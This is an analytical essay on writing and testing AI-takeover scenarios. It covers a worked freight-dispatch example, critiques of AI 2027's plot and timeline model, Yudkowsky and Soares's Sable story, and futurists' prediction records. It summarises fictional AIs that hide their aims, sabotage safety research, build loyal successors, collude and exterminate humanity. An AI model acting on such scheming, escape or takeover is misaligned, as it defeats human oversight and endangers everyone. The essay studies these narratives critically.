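The writer should start from the present, with companies, laws and machines that exist, so that others can check the starting point. Steps of a few weeks or months are better than steps of ten years, in which almost anything could happen without an explanation. At each step, the writer names who acts and their resources, such as money, staff, access to computers or legal authority, and then asks how everyone affected would respond.

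After finishing the draft, the writer marks the details the conclusion depends on. If a necessary step could easily go another way, the writer should write that branch too and see where it leads.

The draft then goes to a critic, preferably one who disagrees with the conclusion or knows the subject better than the writer. Christiano has also done this in a talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*. He said that the work of understanding a field well enough to use AI in it would probably be automated too. When an audience member objected, he answered "Great" and let them continue.

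### A worked example about freight

Christiano's and Clymer's stories both use competition to explain why people hand control to AI systems they don't understand. The general claim is that competition will push firms to hand decisions to AI, and that the firms will be unable to take those decisions back. A writer could test this claim by trying to tell it as the story of one freight company. The company and all the numbers below are invented.

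The first draft might be very short. A company with 200 trucks buys an AI system that decides which loads to accept, what to charge and which truck to send. The company makes more money, so its rivals buy the system too. Soon people in the industry no longer make these decisions and can't regain control of them.

This draft leaves out the dispatchers, who make these decisions now. The company could have a dispatcher approve each of the system's suggestions and still get most of the benefit of the AI without handing over the decision. Competition pushes the company to drop this approval only if it costs more than it saves, so the writer has to work out the cost and the savings.

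Suppose customers offer the company 100 loads a day, and each load earns $60 before the cost of any mistakes. A dispatcher needs three minutes to check an offer, so checking 100 offers takes five hours and costs $150 in wages. Without a check, the system makes a serious mistake, such as sending a truck without refrigeration, on one load in 1,000. With a check, this falls to one in 10,000. A mistake costs the company $5,000 if the load is ordinary goods and $200,000 if it is medicine. If customers take the first acceptable offer instead of waiting to compare several, the company loses 20 of the 100 loads because of the delay for checking.

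| Average daily profit from 100 offers | No approval | Approval, customers compare offers | Approval, customers take the first offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary goods | $5,500 | $5,800 | $4,610 |
| Medicine | −$14,000 | $3,850 | $3,050 |

For ordinary goods, the company does better without approval only if customers take the first offer. For medicine, it does better with approval whether or not they do. The argument therefore depends on a premise about how customers buy, which the first draft did not mention. A writer could check it by asking some customers.

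Human approval may also stop working as a check. A dispatcher who has agreed with the system 500 times in a row may start approving its suggestions without reading them, and the system then makes the decisions even though nobody at the company chose that. In 80,000 Hours' *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*, Christiano described a harder version of this problem. If an AI system proposes a design for a particle accelerator and gives reasons that nobody can follow, people must either approve it and see what happens, or refuse and permanently give up many of the things AI could do. Freight is easier because a dispatcher can see whether the truck has refrigeration.

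The table's figures also depend on the company being liable for its mistakes. If its contracts left customers to bear the loss and customers took the first offer, the company would earn $6,000 a day from medicine without approval and $4,650 with it. It would then drop the check, even though the spoiled medicine costs far more than the check saves. Customers who found this out might refuse to sign such contracts, or an insurer might require a human signature on every valuable load from every company it covers. No company would then lose business to a faster rival with the same insurer, so the pressure to drop the check would largely disappear.

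Rivals can see the company's prices and how quickly it answers, but usually not how it makes decisions or how often those decisions go wrong. If it carries 500 loads of medicine a year without checks, and each load has a 0.1% chance of a mistake, the chance of no mistakes in the first year is 0.999<sup>500</sup>, or about 61%. Rivals would then see only a fast and successful company, and might copy a practice that loses money in the long run. This makes the original claim more plausible in one respect, because companies may hand over decisions even when it is not in their interest.

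The last sentence of the draft, that nobody can take the decisions back, needs its own explanation. In a response to the first part of Christiano's 2019 story, Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying "What failure looks like"*, listed five reasons why people might not reverse a change like this:

- Anyone who gives up AI alone falls behind the others.
- Influential people who profit from it oppose regulation.
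- It is unclear for a long time whether the change is bad, because many things really do improve.
- People come to depend on the systems.
- The systems themselves resist.

Several of these reasons apply to the freight company. Its profits have risen, and the only bad sign is an occasional spoiled load. After a year it may have dismissed most of its dispatchers, so to switch back it would have to hire and train new ones while its rivals answered customers in seconds. Clarke thought dependence on the systems and resistance by them could make the change truly permanent. The freight story contains only dependence, because nothing in it gives a system that prices freight a reason or the means to resist.

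A company can also protect itself against dependence by having dispatchers continue to handle a tenth of the ordinary loads. They would keep their skills, and this would cost the company at most $89 a day, or about 1.6% of its profit on those loads. Some companies in a very competitive industry would refuse to pay even that, but as long as others paid it, some people would still know how to do the work.

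A critic who had worked in freight might object that the story leaves out drivers, who may well call the office when sent to collect medicine in an ordinary truck. The objection is correct but does not change the result for medicine. If drivers caught half of these mistakes, the average loss on medicine without approval would fall from $200 to $100 a load, which is still more than the $60 the company earns. For ordinary goods, drivers catching mistakes would make approval even less worthwhile when customers take the first offer.

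The writer's claim is now narrower. Competition pushes a company to stop checking an AI system's decisions when delay loses customers and mistakes are cheap, rare enough to overlook, or paid for by someone else. Taking the decisions back becomes expensive once the company has lost the people who could make them, and more so if its rivals have done the same. The original claim had no such conditions and implied that the change would be permanent.

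The narrower claim also covers only one type of decision. Christiano's stories end with people losing control of armies and governments, which do not sell to customers who take the first offer but have other reasons to hurry. In his 2021 story, people expect automated systems to manage drones in battles that humans could not follow. A writer would have to work through that case separately from the freight case.

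### Evidence that the method helps

The evidence that writing scenarios improves judgment consists mostly of people's impressions. Kokotajlo called his own support for it anecdotal, and said that various people seemed to have found Christiano's stories helpful. The replies to those stories show that readers can find missing premises in a scenario, but they don't show whether readers would have found fewer in an ordinary essay.

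Psychologists call it "prospective hindsight" when people imagine that an event has already happened and explain why it did. A manager might suppose that it is next year and the project has failed, then write down the reasons. Vignette writers do the same when they treat one year's events as settled before moving on to the next.

Imagining an event as certain may well lead people to think of more reasons for it, but those reasons may be wrong. An experiment that only counts reasons therefore cannot show that people have become better at predicting. Their predictions could even get worse, as Tetlock's scenario exercise about Canada suggests.

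Testing whether scenarios expose weak arguments would require a different measure. Researchers could give two groups the same claims, ask one to write scenarios and the other to list arguments for and against, and have specialists judge which group found more of the premises that matter. If the claims were about events in the next few months, they could also compare the groups' forecasts with what happened.

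### Where the method fails

A writer who reaches a gap can invent something to fill it. Kokotajlo admitted in *What 2026 looks like* that he had to make things up to get the level of detail he wanted. At several points a step seemed implausible to him, but he moved on because he could not think of anything better. He wrote that the difficulty made it "painfully obvious how little I know about the future". He was unusually open about these problems, which readers of a smoother story would not be told about.

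Christiano's 2021 story has a gap of this kind at the most important moment. He describes in detail how people come to depend on machines they do not understand, but he gives the takeover only a few sentences, in which machines destroy sensors, seize data centres and stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene. He does not say which machines do this or how they coordinate. He presented the story as informal and part of a longer effort to find plausible ones, so the gap needs further work but does not refute the story.

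Revising a scenario to answer an objection can make it more convincing but less probable. If a critic says that the US government would step in, for example, the writer might add that a disputed election has distracted it. The story now makes more sense, but it also requires a disputed election. It would be better to lower the estimated probability that the government fails to act, and perhaps to leave the reason open. AI Impacts' method of revising until the objections subside may therefore produce very coherent stories that become less probable with each revision.

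People can also introduce mistakes when they make somebody else's story more specific. In his summary of the discussion about Christiano's 2019 story, Ben Pace said he had probably made the most errors where he emphasized concrete details more than Christiano did.

Choosing the most plausible event at each step also makes a scenario too calm. Suppose there is a 25% chance each year of a major surprise, such as a war or a financial crisis. In any one year a surprise is less likely than not, so a careful writer leaves it out. But the chance of at least one surprise in five years is 1 − 0.75<sup>5</sup>, or about 76%, so the resulting five-year history is probably wrong in an important way. Christiano wrote in 2019 that any precise vision of a catastrophe would necessarily be highly unlikely, and the same applies to precise visions of safety.

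The hardest limit to overcome is that one author decides what everybody does. A writer can make the AI system win by making the engineers careless, or lose by making them alert. Even an honest writer's general view of the subject influences which events seem realistic. Christiano told Shulman that he expected people to solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe, so the failures that seemed most realistic to him were close calls. He suggested that somebody who expected things to go badly would find complete failure more realistic. Authors also can't easily write the moves of a system much more intelligent than they are.

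### Tabletop exercises

In a tabletop exercise, people play different sides, such as the president, the head of an AI company and the AI system. Each player decides what their side does next, usually without knowing what the others plan, and a referee decides what happens as a result. Climateer Invest's *The AI 2027 Report* (2025), a repost of the introduction to *AI 2027*, lists wargames, trends and expert comments among the things that informed the scenario.

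For the freight example, six people could play the owner, a dispatcher, a customer, a rival, an insurer and the supplier of the AI system. If the insurer's player demanded in the first round that someone sign for every valuable load, the others would have to respond, whereas an author writing alone might not have thought of the insurer. The players could also include someone who has done the job, since a real insurance underwriter will probably have a better idea of what insurers would accept.

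An exercise like this only partly solves the problem. The referee still has to decide whether an attack succeeds or a customer leaves, and may rely on the same assumptions as the author. The players know what the exercise is about and may act more boldly than they would with real money or lives at stake. If an AI system takes control in six games out of ten, the probability of a takeover is not necessarily 60%, because all ten games may have started from the same situation, with the same referee and with a person guessing what the AI system would do.

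## Two takeover narratives of 2025 and the disputes over them

Kokotajlo and his colleagues ran about 25 tabletop exercises while writing *AI 2027*, which they published in April 2025. That September, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that includes a story about an AI called Sable. Both narratives can end with machines in control and humanity dead. But Kokotajlo's team offered its events as a forecast, while Yudkowsky and Soares offered theirs as an illustration, so a mistake in the plot matters more for *AI 2027*.

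### How *AI 2027* came about

Kokotajlo wrote internal reports at OpenAI on how a race to build human-level AI might unfold. He left in 2024 because he thought the company was acting recklessly, according to The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025). He then founded the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario. The blogger Scott Alexander joined as a part-time volunteer and worked on making the text engaging, as he describes in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*.

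The team wrote forwards from the present, as Kokotajlo had for *What 2026 looks like*, then discarded the draft and started over. The first ending they finished depicted a disaster. They say they were not aiming for one, and that they added a second branch because they also wanted to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same starting point.

They thought that claims about the future were often frustratingly vague, so they gave dates and quantities wherever they could. They invited readers to dispute the scenario and promised thousands of dollars in prizes for the best alternatives, which they particularly wanted from people who disagreed with them. They argued that such public commitments would let people check years later who had been right. They said the scenario was not a recommendation: "Our goal is predictive accuracy."

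### The plot and its two endings

The fictional company OpenBrain uses AI systems to speed up its own AI research. The writers measure the speedup with a multiplier, where 3 means that OpenBrain finds as many improvements to its methods in one week as it would have found in three weeks without AI.

| Date in the story | OpenBrain's newest system | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5 |
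| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 4 |
| June 2027 | Improved Agent-3 | 10 |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | 50 |

China steals Agent-2, and DeepCent, China's leading company, stays a few months behind OpenBrain. OpenBrain's training mostly rewards success at difficult tasks and can check honesty only where there are clear right answers. Agent-4 therefore develops its own aims and secretly sabotages the research that might expose them. OpenBrain's safety researchers find suspicious signs but no proof. Someone leaks their memo to the press, and a committee of officials and company leaders must decide whether to keep using Agent-4.

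In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. OpenBrain makes quick fixes that remove the warning signs but not the problem. Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, to protect Agent-4's interests, and Agent-5 wins the trust of officials by giving them excellent advice. The United States and China let their AI systems direct an arms build-up. The two systems then arrange a peace treaty that replaces them with a joint successor, which inherits their aims instead of people's. In 2030, the joint successor kills everyone because people are in the way of its expansion.

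In the "slowdown" ending, the committee votes 6–4 the other way. OpenBrain cuts the link that lets Agent-4's copies coordinate, and outside researchers question the copies separately. Their contradictions give OpenBrain enough evidence to shut Agent-4 down. It then builds systems whose reasoning people can read in English. The first is slower, with a multiplier of 20 compared with 70 for Agent-4, so the President has OpenBrain take over most of its American rivals' computing power to keep the lead. People survive and grow rich, but a small committee controls the AI systems, and the United States dominates a new world government. The writers approved of slowing down but not of many other choices in this branch.

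The two futures therefore differ because two members of a committee vote differently. This is good drama, with the kind of decisive moment readers know from films. It may also make the outcome seem to depend more on one meeting than it would in reality, where many earlier decisions about training and security would already have narrowed the options.

### What the date meant

Lifland told AXRP that the story's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when the team started writing. The estimates then shifted to later dates. In the comments on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, one of the scenario's writers explained that by then it was too late to rewrite the story to happen a year later. The story therefore kept the team's most likely year, and a footnote on the front page mentioned the later medians.

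The difference between the most likely year and the median can be large. Suppose a forecaster gives human-level AI a 5% chance of arriving before 2027, 15% in 2027, 13% in 2028, 10% in 2029, 8% in 2030, and less in each later year. The most likely year is 2027, but there is an 85% chance that it will not arrive that year, and the median is 2030. A story has to be set at a particular time, and the most likely year is a reasonable choice, but many people will remember the title and not the footnote.

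### Whether the storytelling does the work

In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, analyzed *AI 2027* as a piece of writing. He noted that even Vice President JD Vance claimed to have read it. Marcus found it vivid and mostly approved of its aim of stirring people to act, but he called it "a work of fiction, not a work of science" and argued that it relied on narrative technique where it should have relied on forecasting.

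His main complaint was that the story presents systems that are each more impressive than the last without explaining how anyone builds them. He wanted an engineering explanation of Agent-3 and found a scene in which the President attends a briefing about it. He describes that passage fairly, but *AI 2027* explains Agent-3 two months earlier in the story. One of its two new methods lets a system pass its internal numerical state back to itself instead of writing its thoughts as text, which would carry far less information. The other uses a lot of computing power to get unusually good answers from a system, trains a new system to give similar answers with much less computation, and repeats the process. The Go program AlphaGo learned this way.

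Marcus has a stronger objection to the second method. Programmers can generate unlimited mathematics problems and check the answers, but nobody can do this for questions such as how a 30% tariff would affect the world economy. The writers reply in the text that by 2027 AI systems will judge the quality of such work well enough for the method to spread beyond mathematics and coding. They assert this without demonstrating it, and the later part of the story depends on it.

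The plot also depends heavily on the first method. The writers admit, as a thriller writer would have no reason to, that if AI systems still reason mostly in honest English when they take over AI research, people would notice bad aims much more easily and the story would be "importantly different and more optimistic".

Marcus also estimated the scenario's probability. He supposed that it required eight independent events with a 5% chance each, which gives about four chances in 100 billion. This is the probability of the exact story, it assumes independence for simplicity, and it has the faults of other long multiplications. His reading of the research behind the date is more useful. Only one of the three forecasts in the supplement gave even a 50% chance of AI systems with superhuman coding ability by 2027, and the story depends on more than superhuman coding. Readers absorbed in the plot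 could easily miss this.

He wrongly claimed that the team described no other scenarios, though he conceded in a footnote that there are two endings. He was also wrong that the team never considered working with China. In the slowdown ending, diplomats discuss a joint international project and an international regulator, but reject both because neither government trusts the other. A critic could reasonably say that the scenario gives up on cooperation too quickly.

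Marcus thought the scenario might speed up the race it warns against, because a story in which superintelligence is imminent makes AI companies look like a good investment, and one about rivalry with China strengthens the hawks in both countries. He may be right, but he offered no evidence of either effect, and his argument has no bearing on whether the forecast is accurate.

### The curve behind the date

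Five research supplements accompany the story, covering computing power, timelines, the speed of later progress, AI systems' goals, and security. The timelines supplement forecasts when OpenBrain will have a superhuman coder, a system that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, but much faster and more cheaply.

The simulations in *AI 2027* begin with measurements by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. METR estimates a system's time horizon, the length of the tasks it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. *AI 2027* cites METR's finding that this length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and about every four months after that.

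In June 2025, an online writer called titotal published a long criticism of the simulations and their code. The main technical target was a curve to which the team gave a probability of about 40%. In ordinary exponential growth, every doubling takes the same time. In this curve, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The simulation started with a time horizon of 15 minutes and a first doubling of about 4.5 months, so the next doublings take 4.05 months, 3.65 months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings then take only a limited time:

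4.5 + 4.05 + 3.65 + … = 4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

The time horizon therefore becomes infinite in less than four years. The table compares this curve with steady growth, counting a work year as 2,000 hours.

| Doublings | Time horizon | Months, if each doubling takes 10% less time | Months, if every doubling takes 4.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 hours | 18 | 23 |
| 10 | 256 hours | 29 | 45 |
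| 20 | About 130 years of work | 40 | 90 |
| 30 | About 134,000 years of work | 43 | 135 |

The current ability of AI systems hardly affects when such a curve reaches a very high level. If systems in 2025 could do only tasks that take a person one second, rather than 15 minutes, they would reach 130 years of work three and a half months later than in the table. If every doubling took the same time, the delay would be 44 months. The forecast therefore depends mainly on the assumed 10%, which the original simulation treated as certain.

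An infinity in the formula is not a fatal flaw by itself, because the simulation stops using the curve once the system counts as a superhuman coder, and the formula can be a good approximation up to that point. The team expected growth to accelerate because going from a month-long project to a two-month one may require fewer new skills than going from a day's work to two days' work. This is plausible, but it does not imply a figure of 10%. METR had only 11 measurements, and titotal showed that another accelerating curve fits them about equally well but predicts a time horizon of only a few months in 2030.

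*The practical value of flawed models*, by a reader who had also examined the code and distrusted the curve, repeated two more of titotal's findings. The team had fitted a curve to scores on a test of AI research skills, but the simulation never used it. The team's public graph also did not match the simulation. The team replaced the graph in December 2025 and acknowledged a mistake in generating the original.

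In its reply, *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, the team admitted "a few outright errors". With Lifland's estimates and the simpler of the team's two methods, correcting the problems that titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, had found moved the median date for a superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029. In the LessWrong version of the reply, the team still disagreed with most of the criticisms and denied that the model was bad. It argued that the alternative to modelling is "vibes", meaning unaided impressions, and that vibes with a model are better than vibes alone.

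This defence works only if people know how much of the result comes from impressions. A forecaster who says "probably within a few years" sounds unsure. A simulation that turns the same impression into a 10% reduction per doubling and runs thousands of times produces a smooth graph, which may seem to contain more knowledge than went into it. But publishing the model let outsiders see how much depended on the 10%, which they could not have done with an impression.

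The correction undermines the date more than the plot. If a superhuman coder arrives in 2029 instead of 2027, the committee could still face the same vote two years later. But other parts of the story might change, because people would have had longer to prepare.

### Defenders who stand still

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, left the timelines aside in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). He argued that in the scenario, the leading AI rapidly gains enormous economic and destructive power while everyone else's ability to defend themselves stays roughly the same. Yet the scenario's own charts show cures for cancer and ageing by 2029. If the strongest AI can turn the world's fields and forests into factories by 2030, he thought, the second strongest should be able to fit buildings with better air filters and sensors that detect new diseases.

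Buterin made a similar argument about computer security. In the short term, an attacker with a much better program for finding flaws has an advantage. Once such programs are widely available, developers can use them to remove flaws before release. He thought a high chance that an attack would at least partly fail could be enough to deter an AI that already held a powerful position, though he did not claim that people would defeat a superintelligence.

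The race ending answers this by leaving no second strongest AI on humanity's side. The American and Chinese systems have secretly made a deal, their joint successor has no rival, and governments have come to rely on its advice. Buterin acknowledged that his defences require local authorities that the leading AI does not control, systems it cannot hack, and a public that still wants protection. The main question is therefore whether the whole world would come to depend on a single system. He thought people could still influence this, so he worried about plans to build one dominant AI and trust it to be benevolent. The slowdown ending does not reassure him, because people's survival still depends on a single AI keeping the right aims.

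The two sides are closer on some points than their conclusions suggest. A footnote in *AI 2027* cites an older theoretical paper as predicting that better AI will eventually favour defence in computer security. Buterin also argued that people could resist superhuman persuasion if they had their own AI assistants. But according to the race ending's notes, the plot does not need superhuman persuasion, and would make sense even if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist. This weakens his objection about persuasion but also makes the story harder to believe, because ordinary lobbyists rarely persuade rival governments to give up their defences at the same time.

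### Shocks that do not arrive

Another objection is that very little slows OpenBrain down. Marcus complained that the team ignored the AI industry's long history of delays, such as the driverless cars that companies promised in 2012 for 2017. The story's setbacks include a theft, a protest and a leaked memo, but none of them interrupts the research before the committee's vote. Chinese leaders consider blockading or invading Taiwan, where one company makes more than 80% of America's AI chips, but they don't do so in either ending.

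The forecasts allow for such events better than the plot does. The writers thought progress during 2027 could easily be up to about five times slower or faster than in the story. When they allowed for factors outside the simulations, their median dates for a superhuman coder moved later, Lifland's to 2030. The plot is too calm because it follows the most likely course at each step. Someone who remembers only the plot will therefore expect a faster and smoother future than the writers did.

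The most productive of these objections depended on specific details in the scenarios. Nobody could have found the 45-month limit in a statement that AI would probably improve quickly, and Buterin could find a conflict between the cures of 2029 and the deaths of 2030 only because the scenario included both. Richard Ngo could not criticize Christiano's 2019 story in this way because he could not tell whether its AI systems controlled armies. Zvi made a similar point when he thanked titotal, writing that the way to get thoughtful criticism is to post the wrong answer at length on the internet. Marcus's doubts about promises from the AI industry, by contrast, would apply to almost any forecast of rapid progress.

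### The Sable story

In Yudkowsky and Soares's story, a company called Galvanic develops an AI, Sable, and sets it to work on difficult mathematical problems. Its training has given it aims that nobody intended, and it hides them. Copies of it run outside the company's control, earn money, and recruit people who do not know whom they are helping. Sable later causes an epidemic that leaves a weakened humanity dependent on Sable's help. Eventually it becomes far more intelligent, and people die out as it uses the planet's resources for its own purposes.

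The authors say they invented this route and are predicting only where it ends. Someone who plays the best chess program cannot predict its moves, since anyone who could would play as well as it does, but can be very confident that it will win. In the same way, they argue, people can know that a superintelligence would defeat humanity even though nobody can know how.

*AI 2027* uses the same comparison to explain why its uncertainty grows in the later part of the story. It likens guessing the strategy of a system more capable than the best humans to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. It describes the moves anyway, on the grounds that much of the project's value would be lost if it stopped at an abstract claim that the AI would find a way to win.

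The comparison with chess relies on facts that are missing in the case of superintelligence. People know that strong programs beat weak players because they have seen it happen in many games, and the two sides begin with equal pieces and opposite goals. A competent amateur would probably beat the best program if the program started without its queen and rooks. In a conflict with an AI, people would start out controlling the power stations, the armies and the computers the AI runs on. The argument therefore needs reasons to think that the AI would want something incompatible with human survival, and that its superior intelligence would make up for this disadvantage. A story can show one way this might happen, but the reasons have to come from the rest of the book.

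Some reviewers objected that Sable becomes dangerous through an abrupt leap in ability. The leap matters more than the company's name or the type of problem it was working on. If systems improve gradually, people may catch weaker ones trying to deceive them and learn from it, but after an abrupt leap they may have no second chance. An author can answer that the route is only an illustration only if a gradual route would lead to the same outcome. *AI 2027* is one attempt to describe a gradual route. Its systems improve in stages, OpenBrain's researchers catch Agent-4, and in one ending the committee carries on anyway. The scenario makes a disaster without an abrupt leap conceivable, but it does not show how likely people would be to ignore the warning.

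### Testing a forecast and testing an illustration

If China never steals an AI model and research does not speed up as the table of multipliers describes, Kokotajlo's team will have been wrong about something it tried to predict. Readers can already compare the earlier parts of the scenario with events, which helps them judge how much to trust the later parts. Dates that the writers presented as uncertain deserve some allowance, but the scenario's being a story does not excuse every miss.

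If no company like Galvanic ever exists, on the other hand, that won't weaken Yudkowsky and Soares's argument. A better test is to change the story's steps one at a time. A reader can suppose that Sable's copies never escape, that the public distrusts it from the beginning, or that several companies have equally capable systems, and ask whether the book's general arguments still lead to the same end. If they do, the invented details don't affect the conclusion. If changing one particular step prevents the disaster, Yudkowsky and Soares need evidence for that step and can't defend it by saying it was invented.

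An illustration is therefore harder to refute by observation. The book's main prediction can be tested only after somebody has built a superintelligence. Until then, evidence can bear only on the book's general claims, such as those about whether training produces unintended aims and whether developers can detect them.

Readers can also switch between the two standards without noticing. They may become more worried because they find Sable's route convincing, then dismiss a criticism of the route because the authors never claimed it would happen. If the criticism refutes the step that worried them, they should drop the extra worry. The same applies to *AI 2027*. Its writers aimed at accuracy but also said that they were not particularly attached to this scenario and had explored many other branches. They can reasonably hold both positions if the forecast is about the general course of events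 and its approximate dates. In that case, a reader who was persuaded by the committee's 6–4 vote or the treaty between the machines was persuaded by details the writers did not expect to happen in just that way.

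## How often science fiction writers and scenario writers have been right

Lists of science fiction writers' successful predictions are easy to find, but they leave out the failures. Popova (2014), in *Why Science-Fiction Writers Are So Good at Predicting the Future*, credited Arthur C. Clarke with foreseeing the iPad in 1968, Isaac Asimov with online education and Douglas Adams with e-books. Asimov denied having any gift for prophecy. According to Big Issue's *These are all the times sci-fi writers predicted the future*, he said his story "Everest", which predicted that nobody would climb the mountain, came out after Edmund Hillary and Tenzing Norgay had done so.

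### Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein

Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the foundation Open Philanthropy, had argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century for humanity. A common reply was that people are bad at predicting the distant future, so he asked Arb Research to check the prediction records of Asimov, Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose these three because they were famous for entertaining stories rather than accurate predictions, so their fame would not bias the sample towards successful predictors. He summarized the results in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*.

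Arb gathered 475 files of the writers' books, essays and interviews, about a third of their non-fiction. It searched these for predictions about technology and had people mark each one as right, wrong, or "ambiguous or near miss". They also rated difficulty from 1, for something already generally known, to 5, for something no trend suggested. Most predictions had no date, so Arb generally gave them the average time horizon of the same writer's dated predictions. The table covers predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead. The last column, which Karnofsky did not use, counts everything ambiguous as wrong.

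| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Share right, ignoring the ambiguous | Share right, out of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

On the predictions that Arb rated 4 or 5 for difficulty, Asimov got 10 right and 11 wrong, Clarke got 14 right and 10 wrong, and Heinlein got 1 right and 16 wrong.

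None of these predictions came from fiction. The scores measure how accurate three people who liked thinking about the future were when they said what they expected. They don't measure whether the robots in Asimov's stories or the computers in Clarke's resemble real ones, so they give no reason to trust a novel's account of AI.

In 1964, Asimov correctly predicted that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars and that people would read documents on the screens of their phones. He wrongly expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Heinlein predicted that people would still be looking for a cure for the common cold, but Karnofsky found another source in which Heinlein said medicine would conquer it.

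Karnofsky thought Asimov looked impressive, Clarke fairly solid and Heinlein unserious, and that their record as a whole was fine, though he acknowledged that there was no clear standard for how many correct predictions would be good. Luu, in *Futurist predictions*, thought Karnofsky had been too generous. Luu objected to leaving out near misses, which are still misses, and to some of the predictions that Arb had marked as right. One was a series of questions about whether computers would make sports less interesting. Another said that something "may well" happen, which nothing could prove wrong. Even so, Luu found that with near misses counted as misses, all three writers still scored significantly higher than the professional futurists Luu had graded.

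A futurist's score can depend more on who grades the predictions than on who made them. Luu examined a claim that 86% of the inventor Ray Kurzweil's predictions had come true. Of the 59 predictions Luu could rate on the list that the claim cited, he judged 4 (7%) to be right. For example, Kurzweil had predicted that by 2009 people would use computers the size of rings, pins, credit cards and books. Luu marked this wrong because only the book-sized ones existed, but a lenient grader might have given some credit. Luu also gave the economist Bryan Caplan 100%, mostly for very conservative predictions, so a high score can mean that the forecaster avoided difficult questions.

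A forecaster's confidence also has to match their accuracy. Karnofsky cited a study in which about 45% of the forecasts in *The Year 2000*, a well-known work of professional futurism by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, were judged accurate. His colleague Luke Muehlhauser read the book as claiming 90–95% confidence. On the Brier score, where lower is better, a forecaster who always says 95% and is right 45% of the time gets about 1.0, twice the score of one who always says 50%. Karnofsky replied that the book could be overconfident and still contain interesting predictions with a reasonable chance of being right. This is fair, but a reader deciding how much to rely on a forecast needs to know both how often the forecaster is right and how overconfident they are.

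### Kokotajlo's essay about 2026

Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 looks like* in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out. He went through it with an interviewer in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026). *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) had already graded its first three years of predictions, and the last column gives the results.

| Year | Some of the predictions | What happened | Claims graded completely right |
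|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | People combine AI programs into "bureaucracies" that call on each other and review each other's work | Developers now build such systems and call them agent frameworks | 7 of 9 |
| 2023 | Training a leading model costs over $100 million, and revenue covers it | Right | 5 of 10 |
| 2024 | The US restricts chip sales to China, the chip shortage eases, and AI propaganda spreads widely | The restrictions came in 2022, the shortage got worse, and there was much less visible propaganda | 7 of 16 |
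| 2025 | AI improves by running for longer, not by getting bigger, and agents learn by playing games such as Diplomacy | Mostly right about running for longer, but companies trained agents on mathematics, coding and web research | Not graded |
| 2026 | AI assistants become common, and political groups use separate versions of the internet | Right about assistants, wrong about the internet | Not graded |

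The grader marked 19 of the 35 claims completely right, 9 partly right or ambiguous, and 7 completely wrong. The post gives the last two totals as 8 and 6, which is an addition error. The grader spent about an hour and relied mostly on intuition. Lifland, Kokotajlo's colleague, commented on the scores. The share of claims that were completely right fell from 78% for 2022 to 44% for 2024, as one would expect when each year's predictions build on guesses about the year before.

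Kokotajlo's essay has a good record for one that tried to tell a whole story. He predicted the move from text predictors to chatbots, then to systems that write notes to themselves, then to agents, and he was roughly right about when each would happen. He also predicted that researchers would contrive situations in which AI systems could profit from treachery, and that people would argue over the confusing results. Collier agreed that this happened a lot in 2025. Kokotajlo said he had asked at each point what the obvious next step was, and that he "kind of got lucky" with the exact years.

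In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander wrote that Kokotajlo "got it all right", then listed exceptions. Alexander was working on *AI 2027* at the time, so he had a reason to be generous. Two of the exceptions were events that happened earlier than Kokotajlo had predicted. The US restricted chip exports about a year and a half before he expected, and an AI did well at the board game Diplomacy in 2022 instead of 2025. A strict grader would count both as misses, but they are hardly evidence that he expected too much too soon.

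The propaganda prediction was a more serious miss. Kokotajlo had expected AI to help divide the internet so thoroughly that American liberals and conservatives would use separate technology. He told Collier that he had basically been wrong, but also that the influence of AI propaganda might be as large as he had predicted without anyone realizing it. This is possible, but a grader can't count the prediction as a success if nobody could notice the difference. He had been better at predicting what engineers would do than how society would respond. *Futurism's Track Record*, which gives one person's impressions after tracking down many old predictions, describes a similar pattern among past futurists, who were far better at judging what would become feasible than at predicting its social consequences, and were often too optimistic about timing.

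This essay is known partly because it did well. Grading the other AI Impacts vignettes whose writers were also trying to be accurate would show whether its success was typical.

### How fast events have followed *AI 2027*

In February 2026, the AI Futures Project graded its own scenario, *AI 2027*, in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. It concluded that the progress it could measure was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and that most of the other predictions were on pace.

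"Pace" is how quickly something happens in reality relative to the scenario. If a company's revenue doubles in six months in the scenario but takes nine in reality, the pace is 6/9, or 67%. Pace doesn't measure the share of predictions that came true, so a scenario could get every event right, in the right order, and still have a pace of 50% because everything took twice as long.

The team used this pace to adjust the story's dates. In the story, AI advances from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027, roughly 21 to 33 months after the scenario's publication in April 2025. Dividing by the pace of 0.65 gives 32 to 51 months, or late 2027 to mid-2029. The team expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly in the future, so it moved its estimate to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

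The 65% conceals large differences between the measures:

| Measure | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
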